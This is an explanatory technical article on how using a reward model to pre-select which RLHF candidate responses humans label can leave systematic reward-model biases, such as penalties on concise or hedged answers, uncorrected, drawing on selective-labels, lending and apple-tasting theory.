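# Blind spots that persist when a reward model decides which responses humans review

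## How a reward model comes to choose what people review

A reward model, trained on human comparisons, gives a response a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions helpfully. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, and training pushes it towards higher scores.

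Human judgements cost money, so a team may also use its existing reward model before annotation, to score a large batch of candidate responses and send only some of them to annotators. This step is called pre-ranking. The candidates that annotators see are the shown set, and the rest are the hidden set. If the reward model scores a good response too low, that response may end up in the hidden set. Nobody then judges it, so the next reward model learns from data that doesn't include the mistake.

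### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) summarizes RLHF in four steps. People rank several outputs of a language model. Developers then merge the rankings where more than one person judged the same output, fit a reward model to the rankings, and use its scores to fine-tune the language model.

For a prompt such as "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?", the policy writes two responses. An annotator reads them side by side and marks the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that teams commonly reduce that scale to a win or loss before training. The winner only has to be better than the other response, even if both are poor, so the choice of which responses to compare affects what the reward model can learn from the label.

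The usual way to turn wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the formula gives A a 77% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts more probable. If the annotator chose A, training widens the gap weakly (in proportion to 0.23), because the formula already made that outcome likely. If the annotator chose B, training narrows the gap more than three times as strongly (0.77). A pair without a verdict has no effect on this training.

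Reward modelling is much harder than rating sports teams in that each response is typically compared with only one other, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Some 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons there. A single comparison is too little to estimate a response's score, so the reward model has to rely on features of the text. This lets it score responses that nobody has compared, but an error about a feature, such as a numbered list or an expression of doubt, affects the score of every response that has the feature.

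Once the reward model is ready, the team trains the policy on its scores, and the cycle repeats with new responses. Lambert reports that annotation vendors deliver in weekly batches and that teams want comparisons of text from the current family of models, because each model has its own writing patterns. By the second round, the reward model has influenced both the candidate responses and which of them people review.

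### Why teams rank before they label

Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 over roughly six weeks, and much of that money can go to comparisons that teach little. He shows an example in which ChatGPT offered him two completions with very similar content. Sun and colleagues calculate how such similarity affects label accuracy, assuming that the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve and that annotators make more mistakes as the gap in quality shrinks. With a modest spread in quality and moderately skilled annotators, people would label about 67.5% of random pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. If the product of squared skill and variance in quality were ten times larger, accuracy would rise to 84%. These figures come from an assumed curve, not measurements of real annotators, but they are a reason to choose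 pairs with some care.

Eight responses to each of 50,000 prompts make 1.4 million same-prompt pairs, far more than most budgets cover, so most teams have to choose which pairs people review. They can draw pairs at random or use the reward model to select them.

The simplest form of pre-ranking shows annotators only the top k of n responses. The policy writes eight answers to the rice question, the reward model scores them, and annotators compare the two highest-scoring answers. The other six get no label. If the scores track quality at all, the top two are closer in quality than a random pair and so, by Sun and colleagues' reasoning, harder to tell apart.

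A team can instead drop every candidate that scores below a fixed threshold, such as zero. All eight responses to an easy prompt may pass while none pass for a difficult one, so whole topics can disappear from the labelling queue. Also, under the formula, adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the probabilities within that prompt unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore don't determine how scores for rice compare with scores for tax law, but a team that uses a single threshold treats them as comparable.

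In other schemes, people review only the doubtful cases. For example, if two reward models both score answer A above answer B, the team records A as the winner without asking anyone. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the data, and a reward model trained on those labels picks out the ones that are probably wrong. People correct these, and the labels that look reliable are kept. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) likewise keep pairs on which their reward model is confident, although language models, not people, would have done the check they skip at that stage. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they err independently. Two reward models trained on overlapping data can both favor bullet points and agree on the wrong winner.

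Finally, annotators may see every candidate already ranked by the reward model, with permission to change the order. The suggested ranking can influence their judgment, so errors can remain even after people review the responses. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found such anchoring among crowdworkers who labelled a deliberately ambiguous task with suggestions from a language model, but cautions that specialists might be less susceptible.

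### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a systematic reward-model error that persists because the responses that would reveal it are rarely or never labelled. Suppose the reward model gives a lower score to any answer that expresses doubt, and one of the eight rice answers gives the right number of days but adds that it depends on how fast the rice cooled. Annotators would have picked that answer, but the reward model ranks it sixth, so nobody compares it and the penalty on doubt remains in the next round. If the team had shown that answer to people often enough, the penalty would have been an ordinary error that their labels would help correct. Statisticians call the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, the selective labels problem.

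Random label noise differs from systematic error because its mistakes fall in all directions. An annotator may click the wrong button or skim a long answer, but further labels tend to outweigh such slips. Drawing on earlier work, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that neural networks often tolerate considerable random label corruption with moderate loss, whereas ordinary training does not remove an error that points one way.

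That paper is concerned with errors that annotators share. People who work under the same conditions may all favour a confident tone, for example, and the reward model then learns this bias as if it were a real preference. The derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula in Sun and colleagues does not account for shared errors, since it treats differences in annotator bias as independent random draws. More labels from the same people would entrench a shared error, so correcting it requires different annotators, better instructions or some outside standard of correctness. Correcting a blind spot requires less, because the existing annotators only need to see the responses that the filter withheld.

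As a rough test, a team can have its usual annotators compare responses from the hidden set with ones from the shown set. If the annotators consistently reverse the reward model's ranking for one type of response, the team has found a blind spot. If they agree with a ranking that experts know is wrong, the problem is with the annotators or their instructions.

### Reward-model errors follow patterns

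Several groups have shown that reward models' errors follow recognisable features of the text. Pre-ranking may therefore remove some kinds of good responses more than others, whereas random errors would remove some of every kind. None of the studies below used a reward model to select responses for review, so applying their findings to a labelling queue is an inference.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. In ordinary data, long answers tend to differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing them would not isolate its effect. The team instead had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. Because both versions in the pair were machine-rewritten, they differed mainly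 in that feature. The team built pairs for 100 queries per feature, collected three human judgements on each pair and took the majority. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, their preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the conflict rate for structure was only about 15%, but for vagueness and jargon it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance. The pairs were synthetic, in English and limited to single questions, and with 100 queries per feature, each rate is uncertain by several percentage points.

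Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at where this bias may come from. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The models had apparently learned a strong preference from a mild pattern in the labels. Fine-tuning on extra examples that penalised each feature lowered the overall conflict rate to 32.5%, though conflict over structure and sycophancy rose slightly. This method only works on features that someone has already identified.

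In a top-two-of-eight queue, a reward model of this kind would fill the shown set with lists. Annotators would not mind this on most questions, but it would do harm where a paragraph serves better. The bias toward vagueness would do more harm, since an answer with one specific claim would tend to rank below an answer with six general ones, and most readers would prefer the specific answer. The wordiness bias would push down short answers that people actually prefer. From a public set of 140,000 Arena votes, *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter response over one at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. These pairs show that such cases exist in real use, but not how common they are, because they were selected for this preference.

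Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction, by underrating long responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, picked it less often. A review queue chosen by these recent models would hide long, correct solutions and promote short, wrong ones. A team therefore cannot rely on the older literature to tell which responses its own filter withholds.

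All five reward models penalized expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on about 24% to 63% of the questions they had ranked correctly without the suggestion. If such scores decided which responses people review, reviewers would see fewer candid hedges and polite corrections. Whether this is a true blind spot depends on whether annotators share the models' preferences. Fein and colleagues judged the models against correct answers, not human votes, and if annotators also dislike hedging, showing them more of it will not help. There is some evidence that annotators share the models' preference for sycophancy, since reward models in the data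 of Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering version about as often as people did.

Some of the bias is against particular groups of speakers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts in mainstream American English and on versions in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The models were on average four percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferred response on the African American Language versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored the mainstream version higher when software had produced the translation, but only six did on pairs written by people, so part of the penalty may be for stilted machine translation rather than for the dialect. Where models do penalize the dialect, a score threshold would remove large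 numbers of responses written in it before the annotators best placed to judge them could see them.

Reward models also overrate the output of particular language models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score answers from a range of language models to 805 standard questions. It then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, which is computed from wins and losses among human voters. Average scores mostly rose with Elo ratings, but one small model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored higher than models that people liked far better. To measure the excess, *CHARM* calculated two win rates over a reference model, one implied by the reward model's scores and the other by the Elo ratings. It divided the absolute difference between them by the Elo-implied chance of winning or losing, whichever was larger. The results for the five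 reward models ranged from 0.16 to 0.64. If people liked two models equally, an excess of 0.64 would mean that the reward model's scores gave the favoured one an 82% win rate.

Developers had already trained the overrated models on preference data. Zhu and colleagues link the overrating partly to surface habits. In the pairs that one reward model ranked, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the responses it preferred as in those it rejected, and bold text 1.24 times as often. The comparison with Elo is imperfect because Arena users vote on their own questions, not on the 805 in the test. Other studies, using different methods, find the same tendency but a smaller effect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Fein and colleagues found that the correlation between a text's score and its resemblance to one model's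 style was around 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual models.

This would most affect a team that pools candidates from several models. If the reward model overscored one model's answers by as much as *CHARM* reports, those answers could fill most of the set shown to annotators, who would then mostly compare that model with itself. The weaker correlations would matter mainly when two good answers have nearly equal scores, since a small bonus for familiar phrasing would then decide which one gets read.

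## Which errors selection corrects and which it preserves

Pre-ranking hides good responses that the reward model scores too low, so their scores stay wrong. Bad responses that it scores too high go to annotators, who vote against them, and the next round of training lowers their scores.

Three answers to the rice question show how the two errors compare under the Bradley–Terry formula. Answer C has the score it deserves, 1.5. Answer A has 2.0 but deserves 0.5, and answer B has 0.5 but deserves 2.0. When A is compared with C, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 62% of the time, but they choose it only 27% of the time. On average, each such comparison pushes A down relative to C with a strength of 0.35, the difference between the two rates. If B were compared with C, the model would predict 27% and people would choose B 62% of the time, so training would push B up just as strongly.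 But a team that shows annotators the two highest-scoring answers shows them A and C. The average correction in a round is 0.35 multiplied by the answer's propensity, the probability that annotators see it. B's propensity is zero, so its average correction is also zero.

Lenders have the same problem, because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, warn that a model may collect too few labels where it wrongly rejects people, so that it "never ends up correcting itself". *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, a 2023 paper on bank loans, also describes false rejections as self-reinforcing.

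Such an error can begin by chance. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and shares no features with the rest, so other people's repayments don't help predict theirs. The lender starts with a random sample. Say that 25 people in it belong to the group, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the group's true average is 0.1 above the cut-off for approval. The estimated average then has a standard error of 0.2 and a 31% chance of falling below the cut-off. If it does, the lender rejects the whole group from then on, and no later label can change the estimate. If instead the true average were 0.1 below the cut-off and the estimate above it, the lender would keep approving the group, and the defaults would eventually reveal the mistake. The theorem applies to groups close to the cut-off, since chance alone will rarely make a lender misjudge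 a group far above it.

### When every shown response has the same flaw

A lender sees one outcome per borrower, but an annotator compares two responses, and a comparison cannot correct an error that both responses share. Suppose the reward model adds an undeserved point to every answer with a numbered list. When an annotator compares two answers with lists, the extra point cancels out. If all the responses shown to annotators contain lists, more labels will not correct the bonus.

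People can correct an overrated response only by comparing it with one that lacks the overrated feature. Overrating lists and underrating plain paragraphs are the same error, because the reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between their scores. To correct it, the team needs people to review pairs of one list and one paragraph.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula that makes this precise. They consider a reward model that computes a score by multiplying each feature of a response by a weight and adding up the results. For each labelled pair i, let d_i be the list of differences between the two responses' features, and let p_i be the probability that the first response wins. The information matrix is

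$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}$$

The matrix measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. With many labels, its inverse gives the variances of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller standard errors. The factor p(1−p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, and close to zero when one is almost certain to be preferred. The outer product d_i d_i^⊤ is a table of the products of every pair of feature differences.

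For any direction v, such as the weight on concision alone, the amount of information is

$$v^{\top}\mathcal{I}\,v=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^{\top}d_i)^2$$

Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the sum is zero only if the pairs never differ along v. Imagine 1,000 pairs of long answers, each with one specific answer and one vague one, in which people choose the specific answer 60% of the time. The difference in concision is 0 in every pair and the difference in specificity is 1. With concision as the first feature, the matrix is

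$$\mathcal{I}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&240\end{pmatrix}$$

The labels determine the weight on specificity to within a standard error of 0.065, but they don't constrain the weight on concision, since −5 and +5 fit them equally well. A million more pairs of the same type would make the specificity estimate more precise but still provide no information about the weight on concision.

The direction v can also be a combination of features. If every concise answer that passes the filter contains a list, and none of the long ones do, the labels determine the sum of the weights on concision and lists but not how to divide it between them. Pre-ranking makes this overlap more likely, because a concise answer needs another high-scoring feature to offset the penalty for concision.

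If the new labels do not determine a weight, its value depends on how the team trains the next model. If training continues from the old reward model, the weight stays where it was. If the old labels remain in the training set, they continue to determine it. If the team trains from scratch with the common penalty on large weights, the penalty would move the weight towards zero, which could let concise answers back into the set shown to reviewers. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that adds a constant along the diagonal of the matrix so that no direction has zero information. The constant represents a prior assumption and adds no information about what people prefer.

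Theoretical guarantees often exclude this situation by assumption. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) assumes in its large-sample analysis that the average information matrix over comparisons is positive definite, which means that every direction has some information. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts instead from the observation that training in practice relies on past comparisons with limited coverage.

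Showing the top two responses helps with only one factor in the formula. Their scores are close, so the predicted p(1−p) is near its maximum, but the responses are also likely to be similar. A rule designed to select informative pairs can make a related mistake because it calculates p from the current reward model. If that model predicts that people will choose a concise answer over a long one 5% of the time, the rule calculates p(1−p) as 0.0475. If people actually choose the concise answer 70% of the time, the correct value is 0.21, more than four times as high.

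### An example with concise answers

A hypothetical team has 1,000 prompts and eight candidate answers to each, six long and two concise. It can pay for one human comparison per prompt. When people compare a concise answer with a long one, they prefer the concise one 70% of the time. But the reward model ranks both concise answers below all the long ones for 95% of prompts.

If annotators see the top two answers, they compare two long ones in those 950 prompts. In the other 50, a concise answer may reach the top two or may rise only to sixth place, so the team gets at most 50 mixed pairs, with one long and one concise answer. Each prompt's eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 12 are mixed, so drawing one pair at random from each prompt would yield about 429 mixed pairs.

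Each mixed pair contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the information about concision, if the two answers differ in nothing else that matters.

| | Top two | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | at most 50 | about 429 |
| Information about concision | 10.5 | 90 |
| Standard error of the weight on concision | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Standard error of the win rate | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |

The correct weight is 0.85, the gap in score that corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Even with a random sample of 50 pairs, that is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would usually be enough to show that people prefer concise answers.

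The more serious problem is that the 50 pairs are not a random sample. They may come from questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", where nearly everyone wants a short answer, or from prompts where the long answers were unusually bad. Depending on which pairs were selected, people might choose the concise answer in 90% of them or in 50%. If the reward model included every relevant feature in the correct form, training would adjust for these differences and the selection would not distort the weight. A real reward model is unlikely to fully meet that condition.

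Whether 50 pairs a round can correct the model also depends on how many labels support the old penalty. Suppose the training set contains 400 mixed pairs in which the concise answer won only 30% of the time, perhaps because an earlier policy's short answers were often incomplete. Each round, the team adds its new labels and retrains on everything. For simplicity, assume the new pairs are representative and the filter lets through 50 every time.

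| After round | New mixed pairs, top two | Concise wins among all mixed pairs, top two | New mixed pairs, random | Concise wins among all mixed pairs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 50 | 34% | 429 | 51% |
| 2 | 100 | 38% | 857 | 57% |
| 3 | 150 | 41% | 1,286 | 61% |

Random pairs remove the penalty after one round, but with the top two, concise answers are still penalized after three. The new pairs would take eight rounds to match the 400 old ones and cancel the penalty. In practice the pace would change, because the filter could let through at most 50 concise answers at the start but would let more through as the penalty shrank.

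If only 50 old pairs had supported the penalty, one round would have removed it. The filter would then have treated concise and long answers alike, and the next round would have contained about 429 mixed pairs, as many as a random draw. By the end of the second round, concise answers would have won 66% of all mixed pairs. But if the model had ranked both concise answers last for every prompt, their share of wins would have stayed at 30% indefinitely.

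### Why reweighting cannot replace missing labels

This is an instance of the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives two conditions under which statistical adjustment can correct for selection. The first is that the decision to label a case must be unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for the case's features. This is hard to satisfy in bail decisions because judges see things that never enter the data. Pre-ranking satisfies it more easily because the reward model computes its score from text that the team can store.

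The second condition is overlap, also called positivity, which requires every type of case to have some chance of receiving a label. A top-two rule violates it because, for a given batch of candidates and a fixed reward model, each candidate's propensity (its probability of being labeled) is either one or zero.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity rarely holds under selective labels. For example, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so a court has little or no record of how they would behave if released. A model trained on released defendants can still make predictions about those arrested for murder, but only by extrapolating from other people.

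The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides the training loss for each labelled case by its probability of being labelled. A case with a 5% chance counts 20 times, to represent itself and 19 similar cases that nobody labelled. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) notes that this can make learning very unstable when the probability is small. Weighting can't correct for cases with zero probability of being labelled, because none of them are in the labelled data.

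In the concise-answer example, giving each of the 50 mixed pairs a weight of 20 would not make them represent all 1,000 prompts, because 5% is only the average propensity. Concise answers had a propensity of 1 for at most 50 prompts and 0 for the rest. Extra weight on the questions about capital cities adds no information about questions where every concise answer stayed hidden. For this reason Rateike and colleagues, following earlier work, use decision rules that involve chance and give every case a probability above zero.

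A different approach is to fill in the missing labels. De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose using human experts' judgement as the label when the experts consistently reject a type of case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues later caution, in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief, which the observed data alone cannot rule out. The equivalent in pre-ranking would be to record every hidden answer as a loser, which would add the reward model's errors to its own training data.

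### How retraining can leave a model stuck

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which retraining on accepted cases makes an error permanent. In the example, 90% of loan applicants have the feature x = −1, the other 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay.

The lender's model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to a limit B. An applicant's score is θx, and the model converts it into a predicted probability of repayment using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero.

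If the lender could observe everyone, the best available value would be θ = 0. Both groups would then have a score of zero and a predicted repayment probability of 50%. This prediction is poor, since everyone repays, but any larger θ would improve it for the 10% and worsen it for the 90%. At θ = 0 the lender also approves everyone.

If the lender starts with any θ above zero, the larger group has a negative score and gets no loans. The lender then sees only the smaller group, all of whom repay. Raising θ fits those labels better, so retraining raises it to the limit B. This lowers the larger group's score further, so the next round brings the same labels and the same result. If B is 3, the final model predicts that 95% of the smaller group and 5% of the larger group will repay. Its average loss is 0.05 on the approved applicants and 2.75 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 for θ =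 0.

The example proves that such a trap can exist, but it relies on a very restricted model. If the model had one more parameter that raised everyone's score by a constant, repayments in the small group could also raise predictions for the large one. The trap also depends on the starting point, because a lender that begins at exactly θ = 0 approves everyone and stays there.

Comparisons would also affect the model somewhat differently from repayments. In the lending example, each round of accepted cases raises θ further. If annotators only compared long answers with each other, the labels would not directly change the weight on concision, so the penalty would persist without growing unless changes to related features altered it.

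Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each and a population loosely modelled on American credit scores. Retraining on approved applicants ended further from the solution obtained with full labels than their method, which assumes the worst plausible outcome for rejected applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator, which combines inverse propensity weighting with predicted outcomes, did not converge, and they suggest that the fixed approval threshold may have violated its assumptions.

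### Why accuracy on shown pairs can look good

A team usually checks a reward model by holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often the model picks the preferred response. If the same filter selected these pairs, the check has the same gap as the training data. A larger test set does not close the gap because, as Chen and colleagues state formally, the measured error rate approaches the error rate among labelled cases as the sample grows, and that can differ from the rate for all cases.

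In the concise-answer example, assume the reward model ranks the long answer first in every mixed pair, which makes it right in 30% of them, and that it is right in 75% of pairs with two answers of the same type. Its accuracy is then 73% on the 1,000 shown pairs, 50 of which are mixed, but 56% on random pairs. If the filter became strict enough to exclude every concise answer, accuracy on shown pairs would rise to 75% with no improvement in the model.

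De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They constructed a version of the data in which only the calls that staff were very likely to investigate had labels, and they set the true outcome of every other call to negative. A model trained on the labelled calls seemed adequate on labelled test cases, and its failure appeared only when the test included the unlabelled calls. In the real records, however, adding the calls that staff would confidently dismiss made no visible difference, probably because there were few of them.

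### What can break the loop

Errors do not always become permanent. Jiang and colleagues simulated selective labelling on ten public datasets and compared a greedy learner, which accepts only cases that score above the cut-off, with their own method, which also accepts cases whose scores are uncertain. They measured the loss from each wrong decision by how far the case lay from the cut-off. With linear regression and a cut-off at the median, the greedy learner's total loss on customer-turnover data was 47.0, compared with 14.9 for their method. With logistic regression on bank-marketing data, the greedy learner's total was 23.22, compared with 23.23 for their method. The large difference on the customer-turnover data does not prove that the greedy learner's errors were permanent, since a slow recovery would also add to its total.

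Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a greedy learner stays stuck on a wrong option. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. A greedy learner always chooses the option it currently estimates to be best. It can get stuck because of a decoy, their term for an incorrect account of the rewards that ranks a wrong option first but predicts that option's reward correctly. Suppose long answers are worth 1.5 and concise ones 2.0, but the learner estimates concise ones at 0.5. It keeps choosing long answers and observing the 1.5 it expects, so it never sees evidence that its estimate for concise ones is wrong.

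If the learner knew that the two values had to add up to 3.5, observing 1.5 for long answers would show that concise ones were better. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy learning succeeds when the structure of the problem rules out every decoy in this way. When a decoy exists, the learner has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. Linear models can succeed if the learner faces diverse enough situations, whereas models that assume only that similar cases have similar rewards almost always face a decoy. A neural reward model fits neither description exactly, so the theorems only suggest what to look for.

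Random variation in the scores, such as from retraining with a different random seed, can also bring hidden answers to human review. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and all 2,000 concise answers sit one point below the cut-off, about 46 would pass in each round. If they sat two points below, about one would pass every 16 rounds. Noise therefore mostly helps answers that were close to passing, while the most underrated ones stay hidden.

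Sampling from the policy has a similar effect. RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model before this training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^η of its original value, where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. With η at 5, if the reference policy writes concise answers 25% of the time, the new policy still writes them at least 0.17% of the time, or about 13 times in 8,000 candidates. No response disappears, which is one reason greedy learning works in the paper's setting. However, a top-two filter applied afterwards could still hide all 13 concise answers from human reviewers.

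A small chance may also be too small to matter within a real project. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a worst case in which a policy learns directly from comparisons of its own responses and has only two responses to choose from. The reference policy almost never writes the better one, and the learning policy may fail to discover it for up to ½·e^(1/(8β)) comparisons, where β is the strength of the penalty, or 1/η. This is 259 comparisons for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01.

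Training also changes the policy, which changes the candidates. If the new policy responds to the penalty by writing only long answers, even random pairs will contain no contrast in length. A shift toward concise answers can end the loop. If the new policy writes seven concise answers and one long one for each prompt, the top two must include at least one concise answer. If the long one still ranks first, every prompt yields a mixed pair.

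Finally, a reward model can learn about answers people never see from similar ones they do see. Sorting answers into long and concise hides this, because long answers also differ in length. Suppose the two answers in a mixed pair differ by 300 words, and those in a pair of long answers differ by 50. Information grows with the square of the difference, so a pair of long answers provides about 1/36 as much, and 950 such pairs provide about as much as 26 mixed pairs. That could help correct the penalty on concise answers, but only if the preference for brevity is linear in length. People may prefer 300 words to 350 and still dislike a 50-word answer.

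Valdrighi and colleagues turn this type of reasoning into explicit limits. In their lending simulation, the probability of repayment changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants' features. If an approved applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, a rejected applicant two units away must have a chance between 40% and 100%. Over 400 rounds, as the lender approved more kinds of applicant, the average width of these ranges fell to 0.08. For the simulation, they assumed that the lender knew the 0.15 limit, but a lender with a fixed threshold cannot work it out from approved applicants alone. In a separate test, they estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the lender had approved at random.

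## How much exploration theory asks for

To correct its reward model's underrating of a type of response, a team has to label some candidates that the model would have withheld from review. Most of these will be as poor as the model predicted, so exploration uses up labels on poor responses. Learning theorists have worked out how the losses from exploration grow in a simplified problem called apple tasting.

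### Tasting apples that look rotten

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) describes a learner that sees items one at a time and accepts or rejects each. In the example behind the name, the learner either tastes an apple or throws it away, and it finds out whether the apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes. In pre-ranking, tasting an apple corresponds to sending a candidate to annotators.

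A learner that always follows its own predictions can go on throwing away good apples indefinitely, so it has to taste some that look bad. One of the three researchers' algorithms, STAP, sets how often. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) gives the probability of tasting an apple that the learner predicts to be bad as

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{t}}$$

Here m counts the learner's mistakes so far, and t counts the apples it has tasted. With m = 24 and t = 10,000, the probability is √(25/10,000), or 5%. With the same t, it would be 1% after no mistakes and 10% after 99. If the learner had made 24 mistakes and tasted 10,000 of the 40,000 apples that had arrived, counting all 40,000 in t would halve the probability from 5% to 2.5%.

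Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove a bound for a simpler version with a fixed rate, which shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner that sees every label would throw away at most M₋ good apples and taste at most M₊ rotten ones before learning the correct rule. If it instead sees labels only for apples it tastes, and tastes each bad-looking apple with probability p, it needs up to M₋ corrections. Each correction takes an average of 1/p good apples that look bad, and the learner throws away all but the last. Over T apples, it also tastes an average of at most pT bad-looking ones. The table shows the resulting limits on average mistakes for M₋ = 25 and T = 10,000, leaving out M₊, which doesn't depend on p.

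| Chance of tasting a bad-looking apple | Good apples thrown away | Rotten apples tasted to explore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,475 | 100 | 2,575 |
| 5% | 475 | 500 | 975 |
| 20% | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

The two terms are equal when p = √(M₋/T), which is 5% here, and the total is then at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋). STAP's formula has the same form but uses running counts, so it doesn't require M₋ or T in advance.

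*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* applies STAP to a problem close to pre-ranking. A system learns from an expert whose time is expensive and from a cheap heuristic. A classifier predicts when the two will disagree, and the system consults the expert in those cases. Without exploration, it would never find the disagreements the classifier failed to predict. A team that lets a reward model label the easy pairs and sends people only the doubtful ones has the same problem. The researchers ran STAP separately for each action the heuristic could recommend, because some actions were much more common than others. Where the imbalance was large, they also queried more often than the formula prescribes. A labelling team could keep separate counts for each topic or type of response, so that success on common types doesn't reduce exploration of rare ones.

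### How the cost grows

Suppose 10,000 apples come in 100 varieties, with 100 apples of each, and at most one variety is good. Tasting one apple of each variety means making about 100 mistakes. Skipping a variety saves one tasting but risks throwing away 100 good apples. With 40,000 apples in 200 varieties of 200, tasting one of each means about 200 mistakes. The number of mistakes therefore grows with the square root of the number of apples, and the share of apples used for exploration falls from 1% to 0.5%.

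If all varieties but one are good, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake, because the first bite of the bad variety identifies it. A learner that sees every label makes at most one mistake whether the exception is good or bad. Partial feedback therefore adds mistakes only when the learner has to find a rare good type among bad ones, and missing such a type is the kind of error that pre-ranking preserves.

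Raman and colleagues show that, when one of the learner's candidate rules fits every label, the worst-case number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows with √T, or grows in proportion to T. In the last case, the learner never really improves. With a finite list of candidate rules, the number always stays below a constant. The learner tastes any apple that at least one surviving rule calls good, and each rotten apple it tastes eliminates at least one rule. The correct rule always survives, so the learner never throws away a good apple. But with a million rules, this argument gives a bound of just under a million mistakes, which doesn't help a team that can collect only 10,000 labels.

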